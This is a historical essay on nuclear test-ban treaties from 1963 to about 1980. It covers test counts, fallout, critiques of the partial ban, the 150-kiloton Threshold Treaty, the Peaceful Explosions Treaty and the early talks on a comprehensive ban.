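After the Limited Test Ban took effect in October 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain never again tested in the air, but they continued testing underground for almost three decades. Within a few years, critics argued that the treaty had made a complete ban less likely, while its defenders pointed to cleaner air and a series of later treaties.

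### Test counts and yields

The Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945* takes its yearly figures from the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They give these totals for the two largest programmes, which exclude the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

| Period | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
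|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 172 | 22 | 83 | 0 |
| 1961–1962 | 39 | 67 | 136 | 2 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| 1964–1973 | 0 | 389 | 0 | 174 |

The American programme had largely moved underground before the treaty. It carried out 57 underground tests in 1962, more than in any later year. The Soviet programme changed much more, from a total of two underground tests by the end of 1962 to 24 a year ten years later.

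Whether testing rose or fell depends on the years used for comparison. The two countries together averaged 56 tests a year from 1964 to 1973. That was far fewer than the 175 in 1962, when both were making up for the moratorium, and fewer than the average of about 80 a year in 1957 and 1958. But it was almost three times the annual average for 1945 to 1958 as a whole.

The energy released fell much more clearly. Atomic Archive's *Total Nuclear Testing Yields* puts atmospheric tests at 141 megatons for the United States and 247 for the Soviet Union, all before August 1963. Each country's underground tests released 38 megatons in total, including those of the 1970s and 1980s. The average Soviet test yielded about 1.1 megatons in the atmosphere and about 77 kilotons underground. The average American test yielded about 660 kilotons in the atmosphere and about 47 underground.

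### Fallout

Strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, behaves like calcium in the body and collects in bones and teeth. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2017) describes the Baby Tooth Survey, which found a marked rise in strontium-90 in children born after large-scale testing began. By 1970 annual strontium-90 fallout was 5 per cent of the 1963 figure, according to Delcoigne (1973), in *The Test Ban Treaty*, a set of tenth-anniversary articles from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Philip Farley, a former deputy director of the US arms control agency, wrote in the same set that it had fallen about tenfold.

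Both comparisons start from an unusually bad year. Debris from the huge test series of 1961 and 1962 was still coming down in 1963, so fallout would have dropped after any long pause in testing. Farley argued that it is fairer to compare the results with what would have happened if the three powers had kept testing, since radioactivity would then have climbed well above the 1963 level. That is probably right, though both governments were already losing interest in atmospheric tests, so the treaty may have prevented less testing than the record of 1962 suggests.

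Carbon-14 levels show the same turning point. Neutrons from an atmospheric explosion convert nitrogen in the air into this radioactive form of carbon. By 1963–64, its concentration in the air of the northern hemisphere was nearly double the natural level. About half of the excess was gone ten years later, because oceans and plants had absorbed it and new tests were adding little. Hardly any had decayed, since carbon-14 has a half-life of 5,730 years.

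The treaty's main benefit was to public health, although some radioactive gas and dust still escaped from underground tests. Michael Wright, a British delegate at the Geneva talks, conceded that there was some truth in the joke that it was a "clean air bill", but he insisted that the negotiators had seen it as an arms control measure and a step towards others.

### France and China

The remaining atmospheric tests came from two countries that refused to join the treaty. China exploded its first device in October 1964 and conducted 23 atmospheric tests, the last in 1980. Unlike the superpowers, France went from underground to atmospheric testing, with 13 underground tests in the Algerian Sahara between 1961 and 1966 and then 46 atmospheric tests at Pacific atolls before the end of 1974. All French and Chinese atmospheric tests together, including four early French ones in the Sahara, released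 about 32 megatons, roughly a twelfth of what the other three powers had released in the atmosphere.

In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. In June the Court ordered France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case was pending. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and tested in the atmosphere that summer and the next. In 1974 the French president and his ministers announced that they would move testing underground. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements bound France and left the Court nothing to decide, so it never ruled on whether atmospheric testing was illegal.

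Frank Barnaby, then SIPRI's director, had foreseen something like this in another of the anniversary articles. He thought an international campaign might push French and Chinese testing underground, but that neither country would sign a treaty that privileged the three original parties. By then 106 states had joined the treaty. Their number may have made atmospheric testing harder to defend, but France did not stop until eleven years after the treaty was signed, and China until seventeen years after.

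### The case that the partial ban got in the way

The journalist I. F. Stone made the substitution argument most forcefully, in The New York Review of Books in May 1970. Fallout had given the peace movement an issue that people felt personally, because strontium-90 turned up in milk and parents feared cancer. Once atmospheric testing stopped, Stone wrote, support "evaporated rapidly", and warnings of nuclear war could not bring it back. He gave no figures for this decline, but Kimball and Boese also conclude that the treaty unexpectedly reduced public pressure for a complete ban. Wright defended the treaty but partly agreed, seeing "a slackening of the major impulse" towards international control of nuclear weapons.

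Stone also cited the Senate hearings of August 1963, where McNamara said that confining Soviet tests to underground sites, where the United States had more experience, would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". He added that a properly inspected full ban would do this even better. General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief, expected the military budget to "go up as a result of the treaty, not down". Stone compared the safeguards that the Joint Chiefs obtained to a treaty between the military and the Kennedy administration, and thought they had mattered more than the test ban treaty signed in Moscow.

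They did protect the laboratories' work. The Atomic Energy Commission told Stone that it had spent $206 million on testing in the 1964 budget year and planned to spend $226 million in 1971. By 1968 it was setting off underground explosions in the megaton range. American designers used underground tests to develop warheads for missiles that carry several warheads aimed at separate targets, and for interceptors meant to shoot down missiles. Before 1963 many scientists thought some of this work could be done only in the atmosphere.

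Stone went too far, though, in blaming the treaty for the arms race that followed. McNamara's plan to expand the American force from about 500 long-range missiles to more than 1,700 dated from 1961, before the treaty. The same designers could have developed the new warheads without a treaty. A full ban would have made developing them much harder, so Stone's criticism is right only if a full ban was achievable.

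A comprehensive ban was almost certainly out of reach in July 1963, because Khrushchev refused inspections and the Senate lacked the votes. Stone thought the opportunity was lost later, in the months after the signing. On 26 July Khrushchev said that the test ban did not end the arms race and called for further steps. He proposed freezing or cutting military budgets, reducing troops in Germany, and posting inspectors at airfields and railway junctions to guard against surprise attack. Stone thought Kennedy could at least have secured a promise of wider arms talks, but the closing communiqué mentioned only "a brief exchange of views" on such measures.

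The next decade gives the substitution argument some support. Between 1960 and early 1963, while protest was strong, the United States reduced its request from about 20 inspections a year to seven. Over the following ten years, Barnaby found, the main parties did not change their positions on verification, even though seismology had improved greatly. They held no substantial negotiations on underground tests. SIPRI's *Ten Years of the Partial Test Ban Treaty 1963–1973* (1973) called their promise to seek an end to all testing "a dead letter". The next agreed limit on tests, the 150-kiloton cap, came in 1974.

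Other things changed as protest faded. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power in October 1964. That same month, China's first nuclear test weakened one of the main American reasons for wanting a ban. The Vietnam War followed. Any of these could have stalled the talks even without the treaty, and the dispute over inspections predated them all.

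### Alva Myrdal's criticism

Alva Myrdal, who led Swedish disarmament policy from 1962 to 1973 and represented Sweden in Geneva, became the best-known critic of how the superpowers handled arms control. Earlier, in *New Roads to Disarmament*, Myrdal (1967) had called the partial ban the greatest disarmament success up to then. She thought it had come first largely because, when tensions eased after the Cuban crisis, negotiators had prepared it more fully than any other measure.

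Myrdal objected to the next step. The Geneva conference was considering several proposals, including a complete test ban, an end to the production of bomb material, and a non-proliferation treaty under which other states would promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Myrdal pointed out that only the last of these required no concessions from the nuclear powers, and that it was the only one they were actively promoting. She would have started with a simple agreement against passing nuclear weapons to other states, followed at once by the test ban and the production cut-off. Those two measures, she argued, would have stopped new nuclear programmes and restrained existing ones, and states that hesitated over a non-proliferation treaty were more willing to sign them. The Wilson Center's *Historicizing the Hegemonic Nuclear Order* quotes her advising the superpowers to agree on a test ban in order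 to "diminish the discrimination".

Alva Myrdal grew more critical as the years passed without a comprehensive test ban. According to Kirkus Reviews, her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament* held both superpowers equally responsible for the danger of nuclear war, but accused the United States of starting the build-up and sabotaging several openings for disarmament. A later article in The New York Review of Books used her phrase "subterfuges and half-truths" to describe the test-ban talks.

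India's behaviour supports part of her argument. India joined the Limited Test Ban but refused to sign the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory. It exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The test was underground, so the 1963 treaty allowed it. A complete ban would have forbidden the test if India had joined, but India might not have joined while China stayed outside.

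### What later treaties took from it

Defenders answered that the partial ban had started a process. Farley and Delcoigne both listed the later treaties on outer space, a nuclear-free Latin America, non-proliferation and the seabed, and then the first limits on missiles in 1972. The order of events alone is weak evidence that the ban led to these agreements. But Barnaby, who thought the ban had done almost nothing to slow the arms race, also doubted that governments would have negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty without it.

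Some of what later agreements borrowed from the 1963 treaty is visible in their texts. The 1963 parties had promised not to help anyone carry out a forbidden test. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states make nuclear explosives at all, a broader duty that Delcoigne traced to the 1963 promise. Later agreements also reused the withdrawal clause and tightened it by requiring the departing state to notify the UN Security Council and give its reasons.

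The preamble of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also recalls the determination of the 1963 parties to stop all test explosions "for all time" and to continue negotiations. This kept the goal in a second treaty with many members, but again only in a preamble and without a deadline. Article VI has more force because it obliges the parties to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. Barnaby argued that the nuclear powers could meet that obligation only by negotiating a complete test ban, which they were not doing in 1973.

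Nuclear weapons also spread much more slowly than Kennedy had feared, and only six states had tested them by the end of 1974. The partial ban deserves only limited credit for this. Farley noted that more than a hundred states had accepted some restriction on developing weapons, including several that had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But most of these states had no weapons programme to restrict, and any that wanted one could test underground, at greater cost.

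### Paying for detection

The stepping-stone argument is stronger on monitoring, although that work began before the treaty. Vela Uniform, the seismic part of the American Vela research programme, grew out of disputes at Geneva in 1959. It funded the World-Wide Standardized Seismograph Network, whose installation began in 1961 and which eventually had about 120 stations in some 60 countries. Earlier observatories had used different instruments and clocks, so seismologists struggled to compare their recordings. The new stations used the same equipment and sent their records to a central office, which copied them for any researcher who asked. Neither the Soviet Union nor China took part.

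Vela Uniform also set off nuclear explosions for research, including the Salmon and Sterling tests of decoupling. *U.S. Nuclear Tests (1945-1992)* lists seven of these explosions. A separate branch of Vela built satellites to detect tests in space, and the first two went into orbit a week after the treaty took effect.

All of this was under way by August 1963. The treaty brought the fourth safeguard, a promise to improve monitoring, which gave the research military backing. Farley reports that by 1973 the United States had spent $300 million on research into verifying a complete ban. Moving tests underground also gave seismologists hundreds of explosions to record.

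Countries without nuclear weapons did some of the work of detecting underground tests. In her Nobel lecture, *Disarmament, Technology and the Growth in Violence*, Myrdal (1982) counted among her successes securing money for a seismic station at Hagfors in Sweden, which monitored underground tests independently and published the results. For SIPRI's *Seismic Methods for Monitoring Underground Explosions* (1969), seismologists from ten countries, including four nuclear powers, reviewed how well seismic stations could detect and identify tests.

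By 1973 Barnaby believed that verification "need no longer be considered a serious barrier" to a complete ban. Delcoigne replied that experts still disagreed. Barnaby's published figures are a reason for some caution. His table, from a Swedish defence institute, listed 121 Soviet and 261 American underground explosions between August 1963 and July 1973. Later SIPRI figures show at least 157 and 365 for the same period, so the best public list of the day was missing more than a fifth of the Soviet tests and more than a quarter of the American ones. Most of the missing tests were probably small, and governments with secret stations knew of more tests than the public list showed, but verifying a complete ban would have required detecting small tests too.

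### Two theories of what happened in 1963

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for enemies to reduce tension without first agreeing on a bargain. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. One side announces a modest conciliatory step and carries it out on schedule. It invites the other side to reciprocate but takes the step whether or not the other side does, and it keeps enough weapons to be safe if the other side takes advantage. If the other side reciprocates, the first takes a larger step. Osgood reasoned that mistrust makes each side read any offer at the negotiating table as a trick, whereas a series of completed actions is harder to explain away.

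Kennedy knew Osgood's book, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today*. In *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967), the sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated the second half of 1963 as a test of Osgood's idea. Kennedy opened with the American University speech and its pledge on atmospheric tests, and a Soviet government newspaper printed the speech in full. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a direct emergency link, the "hot line". Khrushchev accepted a partial test ban on 2 July, and in October Kennedy approved wheat sales to the Soviet Union. By then the exchange was slowing. Etzioni attributed this to excessive public hopes, the approaching American election year, and objections from allies, above all West Germany.

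The dates fit the theory, but the recent Cuban crisis and the Soviet leader's worsening split with China could also explain them. Kennedy's opening step also required little sacrifice, since the only American above-ground tests of 1963 were four experiments that scattered plutonium with conventional explosives. Stone, drawing on the memoir of Kennedy's speechwriter Theodore Sorensen, noted that Kennedy doubted the talks would succeed and valued the speech partly because it would make Soviet attacks on American policy less convincing. GRIT helps explain why the mood improved so fast that summer, but not why the two sides settled on a ban that left out underground tests.

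*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that states' record of obeying treaties does not show that enforcement matters little, because states choose which treaties to sign. Downs and his co-authors were answering scholars who had drawn that conclusion after noticing that states usually comply even when nobody punishes violations. They thought these scholars had confused cause and effect, and compared the mistake to judging a school orchestra by its wrong notes after a cut in rehearsals. The orchestra may make as few mistakes as before simply because it has switched to easier music.

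They call the missing measure the depth of cooperation, meaning how much a treaty changes what states would otherwise have done. Their model uses two countries that each start with a 100 per cent tariff on the other's goods. As the agreed cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the agreement, so deeper cuts need longer punishment to hold. The threat of two rounds of retaliation can sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. Their example of a shallow arms control agreement is the 1979 treaty from the second round of US-Soviet missile talks, which would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 per cent. They admit that some later treaties, such as the one that eliminated medium-range missiles in Europe, went deeper without strong enforcement, though they suspect that the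 collapse of the Soviet system explains much of this.

Their list of American arms agreements includes the Limited Test Ban. The test counts give a rough idea of the treaty's depth, meaning how much it required governments to change. It was shallow for the United States, which already conducted most of its tests underground. It required more of the Soviet Union, which had tested almost entirely in the atmosphere and led the world in very large weapons, the only type that Barnaby thought the treaty had really restricted. Even so, the Soviet government also complied. The modest change that the treaty required still removed most of the world's fallout.

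The treaty also had some enforcement because, under the third safeguard, the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. This was the kind of retaliation the model requires, and a violator could expect to face it because atmospheric tests were so easy to detect. Barnaby thought a government that wanted to test in the air again would simply withdraw from the treaty. Under a complete ban, governments would have had more to gain from cheating, because they would have had no legal way to test. They would also have had a better chance of hiding a small explosion. The good record of compliance after 1963 is therefore weak evidence of whether the same governments would have kept a complete ban.

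## 1974–1976: a limit on the size of explosions

Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Threshold Treaty in Moscow on 3 July 1974. It bars the United States and the Soviet Union from testing weapons above 150 kilotons underground. Brezhnev had proposed a complete ban, but Nixon's administration refused, and American weapons officials resisted a cap on size less. The treaty left out explosions for civil purposes, so the two governments negotiated a second agreement to cover them, the Peaceful Explosions Treaty, which took until May 1976. They did not ratify either treaty until 1990.

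### Why a threshold

Early in 1974 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's secretary of state and national security adviser, that his government wanted some agreement on testing at the summer summit. Jan Lodal, one of Kissinger's aides, compared four options in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1974): a complete ban, a threshold, an annual quota of tests, and a moratorium.

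The old dispute over inspections stood in the way of a complete ban. Soviet officials still offered only "national means" of verification, meaning each government's own satellites and seismic stations. In private they also said that every nuclear power had to join, and China would not. A quota was hard to check because a country could set off several devices at once, as the United States had done repeatedly. Lodal saw little benefit in any of the four options. If Kissinger needed to offer something for political reasons, Lodal recommended a threshold, which he called "essentially a cosmetic agreement with little real significance".

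The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the defence secretary's office and the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a threshold too, partly because they feared it would become a stepping stone to a complete ban. But they objected less to a threshold than to a full ban, because a threshold would let them keep testing.

Brezhnev nevertheless proposed a complete ban, with a moratorium while negotiators worked out the details and a right to withdraw if other countries stayed out. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* from June 1974, Kissinger said the Americans had rejected the proposal "in about 15 minutes" because they saw it as a manoeuvre against China. The Soviet side then suggested a threshold. Kissinger thought it would push Soviet designers towards smaller weapons while American testing continued and the laboratories kept operating. Nixon was less keen,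 telling the meeting, "I never thought that a test ban was any damn good." But he expected Congress to hold back American weapons programmes anyway, so he thought an equal limit would mostly restrain the Soviet Union.

At the summit, Brezhnev warned that without a full ban the public would conclude that both countries were continuing the arms race. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from that session shows that he asked for a promise to end all tests within a fixed period, perhaps four or five years. Kissinger refused to accept a date, and Nixon argued that naming one could delay a ban until then. The treaty therefore commits the parties only to continue negotiating towards an end to underground weapon tests.

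The Americans also proposed a review after five years that could lower the cap. In another State Department *Memorandum of Conversation*, Gromyko calls this "a kind of mine planted under the agreement". Kissinger dropped the proposal after Gromyko agreed that either side could raise the matter anyway. Both proposals would have tied the threshold to a stricter limit later, but the treaty contains neither.

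### Choosing 150 kilotons

Soviet negotiators first wanted two thresholds. Tests below about 5 or 10 kilotons would be unrestricted, and a quota would limit the number of tests between that level and a higher one. Kissinger rejected the quota as impossible to verify. Fred Iklé, the director of the US arms control agency, worried that the lower threshold would create pressure to reduce the overall limit to that level.

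Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat who took part in the talks, describes his own side's bargaining in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007). As he roughly recalls, the Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted to keep one or two explosions of more than a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and so on down the scale. The diplomats thought a megaton "limit" would be hard to defend abroad, and such a complicated scheme would have required stricter monitoring than their government would accept. They wrote the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the size limit.

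On the American side, Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974) passed on Nixon's instruction that the threshold be at least 100 kilotons. Verification was a reason not to go much higher. Kissinger told the National Security Council that yield estimates could be wrong by a factor of one and a half to two, which would make a threshold of 500 kilotons "essentially meaningless". The Department of Defense and Atomic Energy Commission's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (1974) proposed a limit at seismic magnitude 5.8. A second *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* (1974), by Lodal and his State Department colleague Helmut Sonnenfeldt, equated magnitude 5.75 with about 140 kilotons in the hard rock of the main Soviet test site. By the June meeting, the administration had provisionally settled on 150 kilotons. Defence Secretary James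 Schlesinger saw little difference for the United States between 75 and 150 and thought 75 might even be better.

Timerbaev also recorded a more colourful version, which he heard ten years later from William Hyland, a former aide to Kissinger. In this account, the American military asked for 600 kilotons, Kissinger cut that to 200 and got Gromyko's agreement, and Nixon then proposed 150 in the Kremlin. Brezhnev went into another room with two colleagues and came back ready to accept 150. When Gromyko held out for 200, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen.

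The American documents support only part of this account. Nixon's advisers had already chosen 150 kilotons before the summit, and the Pentagon's written proposal in June was far below 600. The documents confirm that the Americans proposed 150 in Moscow and that Brezhnev accepted after a short private discussion with his colleagues, calling it "a big concession". The limit was high enough for the American laboratories but still looked like a restriction.

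### The start date

The cap applied only from 31 March 1976, almost 21 months after the signing. Nixon's advisers wanted time to finish testing larger warheads. Schlesinger said the laboratories could complete three of them by 1 July 1976, the start date his department and the AEC preferred. Gromyko wanted 1 January. In the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the final round, Kissinger suggests 27 May and Gromyko offers 1 March as a compromise.

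The American government planned to use the delay for a rush of large tests. In a memorandum of early June, Kissinger ordered the AEC and the Defense Department to plan a programme to finish "all essential testing" above 100 kilotons before the ban began. Schlesinger told the National Security Council that the AEC would concentrate on yields above the threshold. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Admiral Thomas Moorer, suspected that the Soviet Union planned to do the same, because it had sped up its testing before the 1963 treaty. The director of central intelligence, William Colby, saw no sign of that yet. These plans show that the treaty gave designers a reason to test large weapons sooner, but not how many extra tests followed.

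### What the cap restrained

The cap mainly affected new warheads with yields of several hundred kilotons or more. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt expected it to slow improvements to these warheads but not prevent them, since designers could test some changes at reduced yield. The United States could still develop small weapons, check the reliability of old ones, and expose equipment to nuclear effects.

Both countries had also already done much of the work that the cap would have stopped. According to Timerbaev, they had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads, including warheads for missiles that carry more than one. He cites official data for 18 Soviet tests above 150 kilotons between 1969 and 1973, and press reports for seven American ones. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had once hoped that a threshold would keep the Soviet Union from developing compact warheads able to destroy American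 missile silos. By March 1974 they thought Soviet designers had probably already tested such warheads.

Nixon's advisers disagreed about which side would gain. Soviet missiles could carry heavier payloads, and Soviet designers had concentrated on high yields. Schlesinger thought the treaty favoured the Soviet Union. It could still catch up in the smaller, more efficient warheads where the United States led, while the Americans could no longer develop large ones. Kissinger replied that the cap would keep the Soviet Union from using its heavier payloads to produce much bigger explosions. But Schlesinger doubted that the matter was very important. He said that progress now depended more on accuracy than on warhead design, and that even a complete halt to testing would not severely damage the United States.

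### Test sites, calibration and accidental breaches

The treaty relies on national means of verification and forbids either side to interfere with the other's. A protocol, which the Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1976) reproduces with the treaty, was supposed to make those means more accurate. It confines weapon tests to listed sites and treats every underground explosion at those sites as a weapon test, whatever its stated purpose. Each government must give the other:

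- the boundaries of its test sites and of each geologically distinct area within them
- the density, porosity and water content of the rock, the depth of the water table, and the speed of seismic waves through the rock
- the coordinates of each test after it has taken place
- the yield, time, depth and position of two past or future explosions in each area, for calibration.

The calibration explosions had to be between 15 and 150 kilotons, and as near to 150 as possible. The formula that converts magnitude to yield depends on the local rock. Two explosions of known yield are in principle enough to fit it, though measurement error leaves some doubt. The method also depends on each government reporting its yields honestly, and the White House said it would check the Soviet data against other information.

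However, the protocol postponed the exchange of geological and calibration data until the two governments exchanged their ratification papers, though they promised to let each other see the data shortly before that. These data would best show whether each side was keeping to the limit.

Designers cannot predict a yield exactly. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nuclear Weapon Test Bans* (2017) gives the example of a device that is expected to yield 145 kilotons but yields more. The governments therefore agreed, outside the treaty text, that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could still ask for consultations about them.

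This raised the question of how close to the limit a laboratory could aim, since many tests designed for exactly 150 kilotons are likely to exceed it. In 1976 Iklé told the White House that the American position on this question was uncertain, and officials began working on tighter criteria.

### Why civil explosions needed their own treaty

A nuclear device that can dig a canal can also destroy a city, and a government can learn about weapons by exploding it. Both superpowers had programmes for civil nuclear explosions. The American one, Plowshare, carried out 27 explosions, the last in 1973, and tried to increase the output of gas fields. By 1974 officials had found no use that was both practical and worth the cost. Timerbaev counts 124 Soviet civil explosions between 1965 and 1988. Soviet engineers used or planned to use them to create underground storage, put out runaway gas wells, explore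 the Earth's crust and dig canals. In 1971 they set off three 15-kiloton charges together in the Perm region to test canal building.

India then showed how a country could use a civil label to keep its options open. Months before India's first nuclear explosion, Lodal noted that India wanted any complete ban to allow civil explosions, and that this exception would let it "in effect exercise its nuclear option". On 18 May 1974 the Indian foreign secretary telephoned the American embassy to report a peaceful nuclear explosion, according to the State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976*. Six weeks later, the superpowers signed a treaty that treated peaceful explosions as a separate category. In *Telegram 171545 From the Department of State to All Diplomatic Posts*, Kissinger had to give American diplomats arguments against the idea that Washington now thought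 peaceful and military nuclear explosive technology could generally be told apart.

Disagreement over civil nuclear explosions nearly prevented the Threshold Treaty. At the summit, Kissinger told Gromyko that the Senate would never approve a weapons limit that the Soviet Union could evade by calling a large test peaceful. Gromyko feared that if the treaty depended on a second agreement, the Americans could stop the Soviet civil programme by stalling. Brezhnev had offered to invite American observers, but Kissinger wanted to know where they could go and what they could inspect. He said the Soviet hosts might put them in a holiday house in Crimea. He also suggested that each country supply the device for the other's civil explosions, so neither could use them to test its own designs. He said he was serious but expected a refusal.

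The United States and the Soviet Union eventually left civil explosions out of the treaty and promised to negotiate an agreement on them "at the earliest possible time". Kissinger made clear that the United States would not ratify the treaty without that agreement.

Kissinger said American analysts had counted a few Soviet civil explosions above 150 kilotons in the previous three years, first giving the number as six and then as four. Timerbaev puts the largest Soviet civil explosions at 80 to 140 kilotons. If he is right, the Americans overestimated the yields, which is easy to do without knowing the local rock.

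### The Peaceful Explosions Treaty

The new talks opened in Moscow in October 1974 and took six rounds over 18 months. By 1975, Lodal reported, the Soviet negotiators had accepted in principle a limit on the size of individual explosions, as long as the combined yield of a group stayed unlimited. They would also admit observers if the text presented this as cooperation. But Iklé, in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, still saw the main obstacle as the claimed Soviet interest in individual excavation blasts above 150 kilotons.

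Excavation also conflicted with the Limited Test Ban, because a blast that digs a canal throws radioactive debris into the air. American officials studied whether to amend the 1963 treaty, but the two governments left it unchanged and required civil explosions to comply with it.

The Peaceful Explosions Treaty, signed on 28 May 1976, limits a single explosion to 150 kilotons and a group to 1.5 megatons. A group consists of explosions no more than five seconds apart, linked by distances of up to 40 kilometres. If its total is above 150 kilotons, the other side must be able to identify and measure each explosion separately. The minimum depth for a 150-kiloton explosion works out at about 130 metres, while keeping the debris underground takes about 570 metres. The depth rule therefore allows excavation, as long as no radioactive debris crosses a border.

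The duties increase with the planned total yield:

| Planned total yield | What the host must provide |
|---|---|
| Any | Purpose, place, date, yield and rock type, normally at least 90 days before workers begin placing the devices |
| Over 50 kilotons | Number, position, depth and yield of the devices |
| Over 75 kilotons | Detailed geology of the site |
| Over 100 kilotons | At least 180 days' notice, maps and a list of facilities, and access for observers if both sides agree they are needed |
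| Over 150 kilotons | Access for observers as of right, with instruments to measure each yield |

Observers were essential for large groups of explosions because distant seismographs would register only the combined yield. They could examine rock samples, check that the project matched its stated purpose, and lower instruments into the holes that contained the devices. One such instrument, SLIFER, measures the speed of the shock wave as it travels through the rock. Analysts can calculate the yield from that speed. Observers could not examine the nuclear device or seek information about its construction.

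A Joint Consultative Commission would discuss doubts about compliance and work out further details of inspection. Neither side could end the Peaceful Explosions Treaty while the Threshold Treaty remained in force, so neither could reopen the loophole for civil explosions.

Khrushchev had refused all inspections in 1963, but his successors now agreed to let Americans bring measuring equipment to nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. President Gerald Ford called the treaty "an historic milestone" when he signed it (Office of the Historian). The treaty gave later negotiators detailed inspection rules that the Soviet government had already accepted. This is better evidence of a stepping-stone effect than anything in the Threshold Treaty.

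The concession was still narrow, because observers could visit only explosions that the host had announced. A complete ban would require visits to suspicious events that the host denied were nuclear tests. In March 1976 the American delegation was instructed to seek observers for single explosions above 100 kilotons whenever the verifying side wanted them, according to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 321* (1976). It settled for a rule that allowed observers at those explosions only if both sides agreed. None of the Soviet civil explosions that Timerbaev describes was large enough to give the Americans an automatic right to attend.

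### A cap that few admired

The main objection to the pact was its limited scope, as the headline of an NZPA-Reuter report in a New Zealand newspaper put it, *Moscow arms pact limited in scope* (1974). Two American officials, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, had anticipated this objection. They warned in March 1974 that a threshold near 140 kilotons would be "an international laughing matter" unless it came with a firm commitment to lower it over time, as Japan had proposed in Geneva. The two governments then chose a slightly higher threshold without that commitment.

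The Atomic Archive's figures on test yields support the criticism. The average underground test in each country was well below the cap, so most of both programmes could continue unchanged. The treaty also requires each side to keep its tests "to a minimum", but lets each decide what that minimum is. In 1962 the Soviet Union complained that a partial ban "legalized" underground testing. That complaint fits the Threshold Treaty better than the Limited Test Ban, because the Threshold Treaty sets a size up to which the parties may test.

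In a speech quoted by the Office of the Historian, Nixon defended the treaty as the first to limit underground tests. The White House release of 1976 added that it would reduce the power of new warheads and that the superpowers would share data on their weapon tests for the first time. Timerbaev saw the exchange of secret test-site information as a sign of better relations. The exchange is a stronger defence of the treaty than the cap, which restrained so little. The cap was also harder to police than it seemed. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had predicted that uncertain seismic readings would lead to unintended violations and international tension, and that a deliberate violation would be difficult to prove.

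By the time both treaties were ready for the Senate, Ford was campaigning for election, and he lost in November 1976. His successor, Jimmy Carter, returned to negotiations for a complete ban, according to a National Academies history of test-ban policy. A complete ban would have replaced the threshold, so ratifying the older treaties became less pressing.

In 1976 each government separately announced that it would observe the 150-kiloton limit until ratification, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The cap was then observed in practice without the exchange of calibration data, so American officials relied on their own estimates of Soviet geology when they later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding it.

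## 1977–1990: the dispute over Soviet compliance and the joint experiments

When Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977, the Senate had not yet approved the Threshold Treaty or the Peaceful Explosions Treaty. He withdrew them and sought a complete ban instead. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), Carter thought the two treaties did little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Supporters of a complete ban also feared that a Senate vote on the two treaties would let opponents attach conditions that ruled out an early agreement on such a ban.

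The talks on a complete ban stopped in 1980. The superpowers then argued for most of a decade about whether Soviet tests stayed below 150 kilotons, and in 1990 they ratified the two treaties Carter had put aside.

### Three years of talks on a full ban

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating in Geneva in 1977. A technical report, *Outline of status of national seismic stations (NSS) in CTB negotiations*, describes the two agreements they planned. A treaty open to all states would ban weapon tests and halt civil nuclear explosions for as long as it lasted. A separate agreement among the three powers would add much more extensive verification. The halt to civil explosions was mainly a Soviet concession, since only the Soviet Union still had an active programme.

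The Americans, with British support, wanted a constant supply of reliable seismic data from inside the Soviet Union. According to a British government draft, *CTB Negotiations*, each station they had in mind would have a seismometer in a deep, narrow borehole, in contact with firm rock, and equipment to record its data or transmit them continuously. The three governments agreed that each country would have improved stations of this kind.

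They also agreed on arrangements for on-site inspections (Ringdal 1987). These used the idea of a challenge, which Sweden had developed in the 1960s, instead of a yearly quota. *In Pursuit of a Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a guide from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), explains the Swedish version. A government that had recorded a suspicious tremor would first present its evidence. The suspected government, if innocent, would want to clear its name and would supply its own data. If doubts remained, the first government could challenge the other to admit inspectors. The other could refuse, but repeated refusals would give the challenger a documented reason to leave the treaty. With this system, negotiators no longer had to decide whether three or seven inspections a year were enough.

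The negotiators had not settled the technical details of the stations. They also disagreed about how many the British should host, because the Soviet delegates wanted Britain to accept as many as the two larger countries.

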